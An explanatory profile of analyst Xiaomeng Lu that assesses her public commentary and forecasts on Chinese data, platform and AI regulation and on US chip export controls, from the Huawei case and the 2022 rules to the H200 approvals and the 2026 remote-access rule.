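# Xiaomeng Lu on Chinese AI regulation, export controls and the US–China technology rivalry

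## Xiaomeng Lu's work and the policies it covers

Xiaomeng Lu is a political risk analyst who follows Chinese technology regulation and the US–China rivalry over computer chips and artificial intelligence. She is a director in the geo-technology practice of Eurasia Group, a consultancy that advises investors and companies on politics. "Geo-technology" is the firm's name for the study of how technology and international politics affect each other. Most of her public comments concern China's rules for data, internet platforms and AI, US limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Beijing's responses to those limits. One response is self-reliance, China's policy of reducing its dependence on foreign technology, above all in semiconductors.

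### From industry advocate to risk analyst

Lu earned a bachelor's degree in economics at Renmin University of China and a master's in international trade policy at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. She then spent six years at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, arguing the industry's case to governments. Her biographies highlight one campaign from those years. According to *Xiaomeng Lu*, a speaker page on the website of the Washington think tank ITIF, she led a coalition of industry groups that won the indefinite delay of a Chinese manufacturing regulation and saved manufacturers "billions in potential losses". The page doesn't name the regulation or show how the figure was calculated, so the figure is best read as an advocate's estimate.

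Lu also worked on immigration policy. In a 2023 podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *Unpacking US-China Tech Policies with Xiaomeng Lu on Two Think Minimum*, she recalled the industry's proposal from about ten years earlier to grant a green card with every doctorate in science or engineering. She added that it had taken her ten years to get through the American immigration system.

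By July 2018 Lu had moved to Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy, where she worked on standards, cybersecurity and access to foreign markets. She became its China practice lead and helped large American financial and cloud companies enter the Chinese market during the first Trump administration's trade war. MIT Technology Review's *Xiaomeng Lu*, a speaker biography for a 2020 conference, still listed her at the firm and credited her with favourable policy outcomes for very large technology companies in eight jurisdictions, including Australia and the United Arab Emirates. In the same period she contributed to DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. By October 2020 she was at Eurasia Group.

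Lu had spent most of a decade on the side of companies that had to comply with Chinese rules before she began to forecast those rules for a living, and she still reads a regulation as a compliance officer would. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Xiaomeng Lu on China's Tech Crackdown* (2021), an earlier interview for the same podcast, she spoke from quarantine on her way into China, a few months after Beijing had imposed harsh limits on private tutoring. Foreign investors thought the new rules would nearly destroy the industry. Lu had been asking parents in Beijing whether their children still went to classes. Some did, and the parents pointed her to the wording of the rules, which barred online lessons for children of 6 to 15 at weekends and in the holidays but allowed them after school on weekdays. She concluded that the business would shrink but the strongest companies would survive.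 A handful of video calls is thin evidence, but Lu typically works this way, combining a close reading of the text with what people on the ground tell her.

Her Eurasia Group profile lists her subjects as "data governance and privacy, big tech antitrust, artificial intelligence, and digital trade", and the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) uses the same wording. Semiconductors are not on the list, although much of her public commentary is about them.

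Lu's October 2021 podcast interview was mostly about Beijing's campaign against its own internet companies, while the one two years later was almost entirely about chips, subsidies and American restrictions. The change probably has more to do with events than with Lu, since clients and reporters were asking China technology analysts different questions by then. Her detailed comments on Chinese data law are therefore mostly older than her comments on chips, and the two sets need to be dated separately.

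### What the public record consists of

The political scientist Ian Bremmer founded Eurasia Group in 1998 to bring political analysis to investors and corporate decision-makers, according to the firm's own history. Most of what its analysts write goes to paying clients and is not published. Duke Kunshan University's *Geopolitics Consulting*, a report of a talk by a practitioner, describes this kind of work, which includes continuous monitoring of events such as Politburo meetings and new regulations, projects for a single client (how to enter a market, which officials matter), and briefings for senior managers. Lu's practice covers AI, telecommunications, supply chains and regulation, according to Eurasia Group's *Geotechnology*. People who are not clients cannot check how accurate her private forecasts have been.

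Lu's public work consists of a few articles, the two long interviews and many short remarks to journalists. Her profile page may make the written part look bigger than it is, because it lists eight items as "Analysis by Xiaomeng Lu", from outlets such as The Wall Street Journal, CNN Business and Nikkei Asia. Several of the headlines read like ordinary news, for example one on Apple's troubles in China after Huawei released a fast new phone, so the label need not mean that Lu wrote the piece. Her part in a news report can be small. She contributed one sentence to an October 2025 New York Times article by Swanson and Tobin on China's new licensing rules for rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. It was to the effect that the world was frightened by how far China would go. The article's argument comes from the two reporters and the several other experts they spoke to.

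Short quotations are also weak evidence because reporters choose which sentences to print, and they tend to prefer striking ones to qualified ones. When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong AI model despite the American chip restrictions, GZERO Media quoted Lu as saying that it "shines a spotlight on the limits of the US export control system". That could mean that the controls had failed, that they had gaps worth closing, or only that engineers had found a way to do more with less. In her next sentence, Lu said that technology had developed in a way regulators failed to anticipate, which suggests the last interpretation but doesn't confirm it.

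The interviews are better sources because they preserve Lu's hedges. They also show how often she relays what others think or say. She calls one forecast about talks between American and Chinese stock market regulators "the Eurasia Group's view", and takes her figures for Chinese economic growth from a colleague just back from meeting policymakers in China. Elsewhere she reports what a Chinese diplomat or an American minister has said. A statement from Lu may therefore be her own judgement, her firm's or a third party's, and readers can rarely tell which from a short press quotation.

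Some of her forecasts are too vague to test. In 2021 the host of the podcast, Scott Wallsten, asked her what the semiconductor market would look like in five years, with so many governments trying to secure their own supply. Lu said that governments might find that subsidies returned too little and scale them back, that they might keep spending until they hit a financial limit, or that a few might spend wisely, gain ground and continue. She gave no probabilities for these three scenarios, and almost any outcome by October 2026, when the five years ended, would fit one of them. Her statements about a single company or rule are more specific, and those are the ones worth checking against what happened.

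### The commercial setting

Lu used to work for technology companies and now works for Eurasia Group, which sells advice to companies and investors. The firm says another director in her practice works with multinational technology companies and global asset managers, which gives a fair picture of the clientele. These clients gain or lose money because of the policies she analyses. Eurasia Group has also owned GZERO Media, one of the outlets that quotes her, since the outlet's creation in 2017. Besides the DeepSeek piece, GZERO has quoted Lu in articles including *Enter the chip wars*, on the chip designer Nvidia, and *China's powered-up chips*, on Huawei. A quotation there is weaker evidence of her standing than one in a newspaper with no tie to her employer.

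Lu and Eurasia Group also have access to Chinese officials. Lu mentioned in 2023 that she had spoken the week before with the deputy head of the Chinese embassy. On 4 December 2026 Vice Premier He Lifeng received Bremmer in Beijing and, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier meets president of Eurasia Group* (2026), hoped that American enterprises, including Eurasia Group, would convey "more rational and objective voices". Such conversations are useful to an analyst, and they also show that Beijing cares what the firm says.

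This helps explain which questions Lu takes up, though it doesn't prove that a client or an official has shaped any particular opinion of hers. When asked in 2023 about the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, she dwelt on how many conditions an applicant would have to track. She also relayed at some length the frustration of Intel's chief executive, who wondered where the subsidised factories would find customers if Washington kept cutting off the Chinese ones. She preferred openness to foreign talent, capital and data, with officials kept out of the choice of projects. Her former employers in the industry would have said something similar. That doesn't make her wrong, but readers who care mainly about military risk will want to weigh her arguments alongside those of people who start from that concern.

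### Chips and export controls

Modern AI depends on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that engineers first developed to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games. GPUs can process enormous quantities of data, which suits them both to training a model (the stage at which it learns from examples) and to running it for users. Developers without good chips can still build AI, but more slowly and at greater cost. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Washington bars Nvidia's most advanced chips from China because AI can have military uses, and the ban also helps leading American laboratories keep their advantage. After a further tightening of the restrictions in November 2026, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* that Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest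 internet companies, were warning of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

The ban is an export control, a rule that forbids the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or requires a licence for it. The Commerce Department administers these rules in the United States. In its basic form, an export control applies to shipments, so an American company must get permission before sending a listed product to a foreign buyer. This leaves two gaps. A Chinese customer can rent time on chips that sit legally in a data centre in Malaysia, which the November 2026 rules address. A foreign manufacturer can also make a comparable product outside the United States and sell it to the same customer.

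Washington closed much of the second gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Whether a product is covered depends on the equipment and software used to make it.

The rule became famous when the United States used it against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. The US government regarded Huawei as a national security threat, and in 2020 it applied what Swanson and Tobin call an obscure provision to the company. In their summary, no company in the world could ship Huawei a product that contained American parts or was made with American equipment or software. Suppose that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, wanted a factory in Taiwan to make its new processor. Both companies are foreign, and the finished chip need never enter the United States. But if the factory's production line includes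 American machines, the rule requires the factory to get Washington's permission to deliver the chip.

The rule is effective because the chip industry is spread so widely that hardly anyone can make an advanced chip alone. Lu said in 2023 that the most sophisticated manufacturing tools come from ASML, a Dutch company, and some of the specialised chemicals from Japan, while the leading factories are in Taiwan and much of the packaging and testing happens in China and Southeast Asia. American technology is used at enough points in this chain that, according to Swanson and Tobin, the restrictions covered basically all advanced technology. Foreign governments disliked taking orders from Washington, but many cooperated because they feared losing access to American technology themselves. The Biden administration later built a series of worldwide chip rules on the same basis, and Beijing borrowed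 the idea for the rare earth licences it announced in October 2025.

The damage to Huawei was in manufacturing. Lu said in 2021 that HiSilicon's designs had been a real breakthrough, achieved with heavy state support and punishing work schedules, but that the company could no longer use much of the equipment and factory capacity that depended on American intellectual property. She also thought Chinese engineers had concluded from HiSilicon's success, perhaps wrongly, that state backing could produce more breakthroughs. Many of the same engineers were by then working on substitutes for specialised chip-design software, for which China had no replacement.

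Despite Huawei's troubles, Lu thought complete decoupling, the separation of the American and Chinese technology supply chains, was "somewhat unrealistic". Asked whether the countries were in a technology cold war, she called it "a lukewarm war". She said most companies on both sides still depended on each other and were keeping to their business plans. Six months later, the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022) judged a partial decoupling to be "well underway". This is compatible with Lu's view, since she had doubted only complete decoupling, but the paper puts more emphasis on the ties already broken and less on those that remained.

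### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The Chinese agency most relevant to Lu's subject is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. It leads on the rules for data, platform algorithms and generative AI, which produces text or images. Ifri (2022), a French research institute, lists a central commission for cybersecurity, the industry ministry and a committee for technical standards as other bodies in the field, and calls the arrangement a "noodle bowl". Other regulators also route some of their own requirements through the CAC. For example, the rules that China's financial regulators have been drawing up for banks and insurers include a duty to file certain uses of outside AI models with it, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

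The agency's review of DiDi, a ride-hailing company that Lu said had over 90% of the Chinese market, shows its reach most clearly. The CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into the company in 2021 and had extended it twice by October. Wallsten wondered how a taxi app could endanger the state. Lu pointed to a report from 2016 or 2017, when DiDi and a research centre had used trip records to map the working hours of different ministries. Officials commuted with DiDi, so the company's data revealed their routines. "National security is a very fluid term," she said. She expected the review to end in what the CAC would call suggestions for rectification, and said DiDi would have to treat them as orders.

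## China's rules on data, algorithms and generative AI

Besides investigating companies such as DiDi, the CAC decides which data may leave China. Data localization, a legal requirement to store or process data in the country where a company collected it, became national policy with the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017. Article 37 requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to keep "important data" in China and go through a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. Both terms were vague, and according to *Moving Data, Moving Target* (Sacks, Zeng and Webster, 2024), the regulations for the assessment were still to come. The news site TechNode reported in 2020 that many multinationals assumed the law covered their data.

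### Lu's argument of 2020

Lu's fullest treatment of data localization is *Is China Changing Its Thinking on Data Localization?*, an article she wrote for The Diplomat in June 2020, while still at Access Partnership. She saw "mild interest" in Beijing in looser rules, and one of her reasons was economic pressure. The pandemic had shrunk China's economy by 6.8% in the first quarter of the year. Premier Li Keqiang wanted to halt the slide in foreign trade and investment, and a vice commerce minister spent hours on conference calls with the American and European chambers of commerce. The companies these officials were trying to keep had long complained about localization.

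Two local governments already had proposals for free trade zones, where China tests looser rules before deciding whether to extend them. The plan for Hainan, a southern island province, included a pilot project for "secure cross-border data flow" and easier transfers of personal data out of the country. Shanghai's five-year guideline, from April 2020, raised the possibility of offshore data centres and a whitelist of companies with direct access to the "international internet".

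Provinces sometimes propose ideas that Beijing never accepts, so Lu looked for signs of central approval. In 2018 Hainan had announced that tourists in two special zones would be able to use Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, but the plan disappeared from the government's website within hours. The Shanghai guideline was still online after several weeks, and Chinese media had covered it widely. Lu had better evidence for Hainan's free trade plan. China's cabinet had published it, and Han Zheng, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, had visited the province in November 2019 and spoken of further opening in data governance.

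The last part of Lu's argument concerned lobbying. Washington had raised localization on behalf of American technology companies since the Obama years, with little success. Microsoft had sponsored a legal study that proposed Hong Kong as a data hub for the mainland, with the least sensitive data moving freely first. Lu thought lobbying by Chinese companies mattered more. China's rules limited where Alibaba and Tencent could process data as they expanded abroad. Both companies produced studies of the economic harm and pressed regulators in private. Lu credited them with slightly loosening the first draft of the localization rules and delaying the final version for more than two years, but she gave no source for the private talks. She ended by advising companies to use the opening to shape policy, which was the kind of work Access Partnership did for its clients.

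It soon became harder to see Hong Kong playing a part in these plans. Beijing imposed a national security law on the city at the end of June 2020, and Lu wrote a second article on what it meant for technology companies. Its summary in *China data localization*, an index of The Diplomat's articles, lists privacy, cybersecurity, data and trade as the areas affected. Under the law, police could order a company to delete content they considered a danger to national security, and a refusal could bring a fine of HK$100,000 and six months in prison. A co-founder of Oursky, a local software company, told Fortune (2020) that some foreign cloud providers were already refusing to work with Hong Kong firms. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hong Kong* (2025) describes an exodus of foreign companies after 2020 but finds that many remain because the city is so close to the mainland.

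In October 2020 Lu told TechNode that the argument over data was like the one Chinese officials had when the internet arrived, about how to keep party control of the country while using the new technology for economic growth. She also said that the digital yuan, the central bank's electronic currency, was one reason Beijing was allowing the experiments, but the article doesn't explain the connection.

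Lu stressed the cost to companies of building several local data centres so that they had backups, a cost that grew as more countries copied the policy. TechNode's article adds that a bank's fraud software can't easily detect that someone who lives in Shanghai has just used a card in Nairobi if the Chinese records have to stay in China. Yet TechNode found no evidence that large multinationals had left China over higher cloud costs.

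### Tightening, then easing

National policy on sending data abroad first became stricter. In 2021 China passed the Personal Information Protection Law, which extended the approval requirements for these transfers. Regulators also took action against DiDi and other companies that summer, from which the Jamestown Foundation's *Rapidly Implementing a Chinese Data Security Regime* concluded that they had put security first for data leaving the country. In 2022 the CAC issued detailed rules that required a security assessment if a company had sent abroad the personal information of 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. Companies faced long waits and a lot of paperwork.

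The easing came on 22 March 2024, almost four years after Lu's article. Sacks and colleagues explain the new thresholds, which for ordinary personal information work as follows:

| People whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 | Nothing |
| 100,000 to 1 million | A standard contract or a certification |
| More than 1 million | A CAC security assessment |

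Under the 2022 rules, a retailer that sent the purchase records of 300,000 Chinese customers to its foreign headquarters would have needed an assessment. Since March 2024, a contract on the CAC's standard terms has been enough. The count of people whose data is sent abroad also now restarts every January, whereas the old count could run for two years.

The 2024 rules also let free trade zones publish a "negative list" of the data that still need approval, and companies in the zone may send everything else abroad. Tianjin published the first negative list in May 2024, and Beijing followed in August. Shanghai and Pingtan, a zone in Fujian province, chose the more cautious "positive list", which names the data that may leave and keeps the restrictions on the rest.

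Lu was therefore right about the places and roughly right about the instrument. Her economic explanation also holds up fairly well. Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law professor long involved in cyberspace policy, interpreted the 2024 rules as an attempt to "rebalance" economic and security aims, which is close to what Lu told TechNode. The evidence for lobbying is weaker. Sacks and colleagues say only that the authorities may have responded to some business concerns, and they point out that the change also saved the CAC's staff a lot of work. Lu didn't foresee the stricter rules of 2021 and 2022, but in her article she asked whether policy was changing and gave no date for a change.

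The easing also did little to help the largest companies. China has about 1.09 billion internet users, so a popular service soon passes the one-million mark. "Important data" remained a problem for companies of every size. Under the 2024 rules, companies have to identify and declare such data themselves, but they need no assessment for data that the authorities haven't designated as important. Sacks and colleagues think a company could read this either as requiring it to report its own data or as allowing it to wait for official notice.

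China set up the National Data Bureau in October 2023 to promote the use and circulation of data, while the CAC kept responsibility for security. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argues that security takes priority when the two goals conflict. Cory's examples include a CAC draft of January 2026 on financial data, which would in effect replace the central bank's own classification system, and the penalty Dior received in September 2025 for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval. Cory wants Washington to push for free data flows and reads Chinese policy with that aim in mind, but the Dior case does suggest that the looser thresholds haven't made enforcement more lenient. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum penalty to 10 million yuan, according to Lusheng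 Law Firm's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed* (2026).

### The 2021 crackdown on internet platforms

When Lu spoke to the Technology Policy Institute in October 2021, Beijing was about a year into its campaign against large internet companies. She said these companies had done more or less what they wanted for 15 or 20 years, because political leaders valued innovation and regulators left them alone. The leaders had since decided that the platforms had profited from cheap labour and lax rules without producing as much technological progress as they should have. Lu also saw a motive that Beijing shared with regulators everywhere, who felt they were losing power to technology companies, much as the American government had once felt about the big banks.

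The timing had to do with politics. In August 2021 President Xi Jinping launched a campaign for "common prosperity", which Lu called a populist agenda centred on social welfare, and a party congress was due at the end of 2022. She doubted that officials knew how far they would go. She expected them to overshoot in some cases, and thought the limits on tutoring and children's video games might be examples.

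Lu found Beijing more restrained in enforcing competition law than its reputation suggested. By her figure, Alibaba's $2.8 billion fine was only 4% of its annual revenue. She thought regulators wanted to stop particular practices, such as forcing suppliers to choose between rival platforms or using AI to charge bigger spenders more for the same product, rather than drive Alibaba out of the market and replace it with a state-owned company. The European Union's planned rules for large platforms seemed to her much more sweeping.

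In her best-known remark from the interview, Lu said companies now had to worry about how big they were and about "whether my algorithm represents the party's values, the social welfare centric policy agenda". She was speaking as a nervous executive might. She mainly meant welfare by "the party's values", though the remark sounds as if it were about censorship when quoted without its second half.

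Lu expected the campaign to stifle some commercial innovation in China. She thought TikTok's algorithm and other Chinese consumer products already surpassed their American competitors in many ways, but that their developers now had less room to experiment. She also suggested, in what she called probably a minority view, that the pressure might push money and engineers towards "hard technology" such as robotics and quantum computing. She thought the party would eventually direct the platforms towards such long-term projects.

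This forecast is difficult to check, since nobody knows which apps Chinese companies would have built without the crackdown. A little evidence supports the shift to hard technology. In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal published an article, which Eurasia Group lists among Lu's press pieces, with a headline about China favouring chip and AI executives over internet tycoons at its top political meetings. The choice of attendees shows whom the leaders wanted to honour, but does not establish whether engineers moved into those industries.

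### The DiDi forecast

Lu said in the same interview that DiDi was "really in trouble" and that the CAC's demands would probably involve a major change to the company's structure, which she expected in the months after the investigation closed. She said top executives could leave, the company could delist from the American stock market, or state-owned enterprises could become shareholders.

The delisting came sooner than Lu had said. In November 2021, Fortune (2021) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the CAC had directed DiDi to work out the details of leaving the New York Stock Exchange. DiDi announced the move in early December, less than six months after its shares began trading, according to The Diplomat's *Under Pressure From China's Authorities, Didi Is Delisting From the New York* (2021). The investigation lasted until July 2022. Lu had treated the delisting as a possible result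 of the review, but TechNode's *Didi said cybersecurity review completion a prerequisite for new listing* (2022) explains, using a company filing, that DiDi could complete the review only if it left the exchange.

Cheng Wei remained DiDi's chairman and chief executive. Jean Liu remained president until May 2024, almost two years after the case closed, when she gave up that title and her board seat. DiDi (2024) said she would keep her existing duties and remain chief people officer. Lu was still describing state shareholders as a possible remedy in July 2022, so that change had not happened by the end of the investigation.

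Lu had joined the three outcomes with "or", so her prediction needed only one of them to occur, and one clearly had. It was also the easiest to predict. Later in the interview, she said that if the trend continued, Chinese companies would leave American exchanges in about two and a half years anyway, because the two countries' regulators could not agree on disclosure. She had not mentioned a fine, but the fine of 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) made the headlines.

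Lu wrote about the penalty that month in DigiChina's *Forum* (2022), a collection of short comments by specialists. Observers had hoped the case would clarify China's vague data laws, but she thought it had made them less clear. The CAC accused DiDi of "maliciously evading supervision" but withheld the details on national security grounds. Lu wondered whether the charge was about data or about the company's decision to sell shares in New York without Beijing's approval. She compared DiDi with Ant, the financial technology company whose share sale the authorities had stopped at the last minute some months before, and thought the regulators' moral indignation had contributed to the harsh treatment.

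Another contributor, Mingli Shi, gave a more legal explanation for the size of the fine. DiDi's case began as a cybersecurity review, but the penalty was based mainly on the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover. The cybersecurity and data security laws have much lower limits. Both accounts can be true, since the privacy law made a huge fine possible and political anger may explain why the CAC used it. Lu's complaint about unclear boundaries still held four years later, when Cory described the review system as "a discretionary tool of state power".

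### Rules for algorithms and generative AI

Lu also mentioned a draft regulation on platform algorithms in 2021, citing a clause to stop companies from measuring every gig worker against the fastest one. The final rules took effect on 1 March 2022. They protect gig workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022) traced delivery workers' influence on them. The South China Morning Post's *China's algorithm law takes effect to curb Big Tech's sway* reported that the rules also oblige companies to "promote positive energy" and to let users decline personalised recommendations. Companies therefore acquired a legal duty to reflect the party's values, which went beyond the welfare agenda Lu had emphasised. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) considers information control a central goal of these rules and of the two AI regulations that followed.

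The first of those two, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter images, sound, video and text. According to Sheehan, providers must watermark what their systems generate and make sure it doesn't violate people's rights to their own likeness or harm the "nation's image".

The Interim Measures, China's rules for generative AI services offered to the public, took effect on 15 August 2023. Chatbots must "adhere to the core values of socialism", according to a report on Baidu by DW's *China*. Baidu opened its chatbot to everyone on 31 August. Providers also have to file with the authorities. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) describe separate filings for certain kinds of algorithm and for generative AI services.

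The CAC softened the text after its April 2023 draft. Confino (2023) reported in *China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I* that the draft covered research and development as well as public services, while the final version exempts research and services meant for use abroad. The draft would also have made providers guarantee that their training data were accurate. The final version sets an achievable standard, requiring them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality.

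Lu has made no known public statement on the deep synthesis rules or the Interim Measures, although her Eurasia Group profile names AI as one of her subjects. She may have given her views on both in reports for clients.

China still has no general AI law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls China's approach "small-incision" legislation, in which each new rule deals with one technology or risk. In 2021, Lu similarly described the regulation of internet platforms as mostly incremental and targeted.

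The additions since 2023 follow this pattern. In November 2024 the CAC and three other agencies began a campaign against abuses of platform algorithms. The following May the CAC said problems remained and it would tighten supervision, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). Since September 2025 AI-generated content has had to carry labels, some visible to users and some hidden in the file's metadata. The amended Cybersecurity Law addresses AI safety as well as penalties. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human personality. A commentary from the University of Cologne notes that the rules treat users' emotional dependence as a risk in its own right.

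## US controls on chips and AI

Chinese companies must follow their own regulators' rules on AI, and American export controls also affect how much computing power they have. The US government has revised the controls nearly every year since 2022. It tightened them at first, and since 2025 it has both tightened and loosened them. Lu commented on most of the early changes but has said much less in public about the later ones.

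### Chips and the machines that make them, 2022 to 2024

For years the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips and sold it the older ones. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this "sliding scale" in a speech in autumn 2022. Speaking to the Technology Policy Institute a year later, Lu called the speech a watershed. It had somewhat surprised her, and she thought it pointed towards containing China, or in practice slowing it down.

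The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the policy into a rule on 7 October 2022. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, an account in the American Journal of International Law, the rule restricted China's ability to buy or make high-end chips. Lu put the threshold for chipmaking at 14 nanometres, a label for a generation of manufacturing technology. Newer generations have smaller numbers.

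Dutch and Japanese companies also make chipmaking equipment, so they could have filled the gap that American suppliers left. In late January 2023 both governments agreed to join the US controls. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the American decision to move first a gamble that paid off.

Lu followed how the export controls affected ASML, whose lithography machines print circuits onto silicon. The company had never delivered its most advanced machines to China, because American officials stepped in when one sale was under way. The new Dutch rule would also stop shipments of some older machines from 1 January 2024, and Lu was sure Chinese companies were buying as many as they could before then. She pointed out that Washington had made concessions in return for allied support. The South Korean chipmakers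 Samsung and SK Hynix received exemptions that let them keep their Chinese factories running.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the H800, a version of its H100 chip that exchanges data with other chips more slowly. China could import it legally until BIS updated the rule on 17 October 2023, a week after Lu said she expected the update any day. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) lists the other changes. BIS put the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Licence applications faced a "presumption of denial", meaning officials would normally refuse them. BIS also claimed authority over certain foreign lithography machines with any American content, unless the exporting country had equivalent controls.

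Lu called the Entity List a "one way street" and agreed with a Chinese diplomat that companies had no way off it. That goes too far, since the regulations let a listed company petition for removal. The diplomat's more specific complaint was that Washington gave companies no list of criteria to meet.

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, which nearly all of the most capable AI chips use. It also added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List, but not the memory maker ChangXin. Lu told GZERO Media that Washington had left ChangXin off to appease Japan, whose companies supply ChangXin with materials. She expected Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, to make fewer such concessions to allies.

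### The AI diffusion rule

The earlier rules mainly concerned China. The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration announced on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, covered the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced AI chips freely.
- Most other countries, including Mexico, Israel and Switzerland, could buy up to a yearly cap without special permission.
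- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none.

In 2024 an American cloud company could send its chips to a large data centre near Zurich without a licence. The diffusion rule would have put that project in the middle tier because of its Swiss location, even though the owner was American, while the same project in Germany would have needed no permission. A small order for Switzerland would have gone through easily, but a large one would have required either a licence or "universal verified end-user" status, one of two new kinds of approval that the National Security Policy Center (2025) describes. With that status the company could have built in many middle-tier countries without a separate licence for each shipment, but with no more than 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one of them.

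Lu's criticism appeared in GZERO Media (2025) the day after the announcement. She said data centres in over 100 countries would have to go through an "onerous process" to get licences, even when American cloud companies owned and operated them. She thought this could discourage many countries from buying American products. She also expected the rule to weaken American companies at a time of strong competition from China.

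Her description of the burden is broadly right, but it leaves out the verified status, which the largest American cloud companies were well placed to get. The rule would have been harder on smaller and foreign operators. Her published remarks also don't address a possible benefit. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University analyst, said in the same article that the rule might make it harder to smuggle chips into China, although he thought it could hurt American companies and relations with the allies outside the top tier.

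Nobody can check whether buyers would have gone elsewhere, because the rule's main requirements never applied. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, mentions protests from industry and American partners and allies. The allies' protests support Feldgoise's concern about relations with them. The withdrawal doesn't fit well with Lu's forecast that Trump would make fewer concessions to allies.

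### The H20 and H200

After the October 2023 update, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It calculates much more slowly than an H100 but has fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports broke a restriction on supplying supercomputers. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* had reached the same conclusion shortly before. The administration reversed the decision that summer and allowed the sales for a 15% fee, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* recounts.

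Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interpreted the decision as a return to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. The administration hoped to keep China dependent on American technology. In December 2025 it announced that it would also approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, described as the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China. On 13 January 2026 BIS changed its licence policy for the H200 and comparable chips, so that officials would review each application on its merits rather than presume a refusal.

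*Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by early February. In May the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. A House committee counted nearly 900,000 AI chips approved for China in six months, according to a November Reuters headline listed on the Council on Foreign Relations website. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered, and Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

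Lu has made no known public comment on the H20 or H200 decisions. None of the press items on her Eurasia Group profile has a headline about either chip, and the closest is a CNBC article of 23 September 2026 about China's own AI chips. The decisions bear on her 2023 view that Biden and Trump differed on China "in style, not in substance". That was a reasonable comparison with Trump's first term, but in his second term his policy on chip sales has differed from Biden's in substance too.

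### Renting chips abroad

In the same 2023 interview, Lu said there had been a lot of talk over the summer about extending the controls to cloud services, which let Chinese customers use chips they could not import, but that it had since died down. She suspected that officials had only postponed the plan to avoid disrupting Biden's November meeting with Xi, and that they might announce something more drastic in 2024.

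Washington did not issue a rule on remote access until November 2026, under a different president. The rule came days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, so this time an upcoming summit did not stop Washington from acting. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

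The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies if the companies are from Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading customers across several sites. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

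The American company near Zurich could therefore fill its data centre without a licence, as long as it rented no more than about 760 H100s' worth of capacity to Chinese customers. BIS also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a risk of diversion to China. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt, but exporters must report the sales. This largely meets Lu's objection to the diffusion rule, most of which BIS formally repealed at the same time.

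### What DeepSeek proved

In January 2025 Lu also said that DeepSeek's latest model showed it was "possible to build a quality model with less advanced chips". She was speaking before the release of R1, the DeepSeek model that caused technology shares to plunge later that month. DeepSeek had reported in December that it had trained a model about as good as GPT-4 for $5.6 million, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). By February Lu was talking about the limits of the whole export control system. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further, suggesting that scarcity was leading Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, so the controls might be speeding up China's progress.

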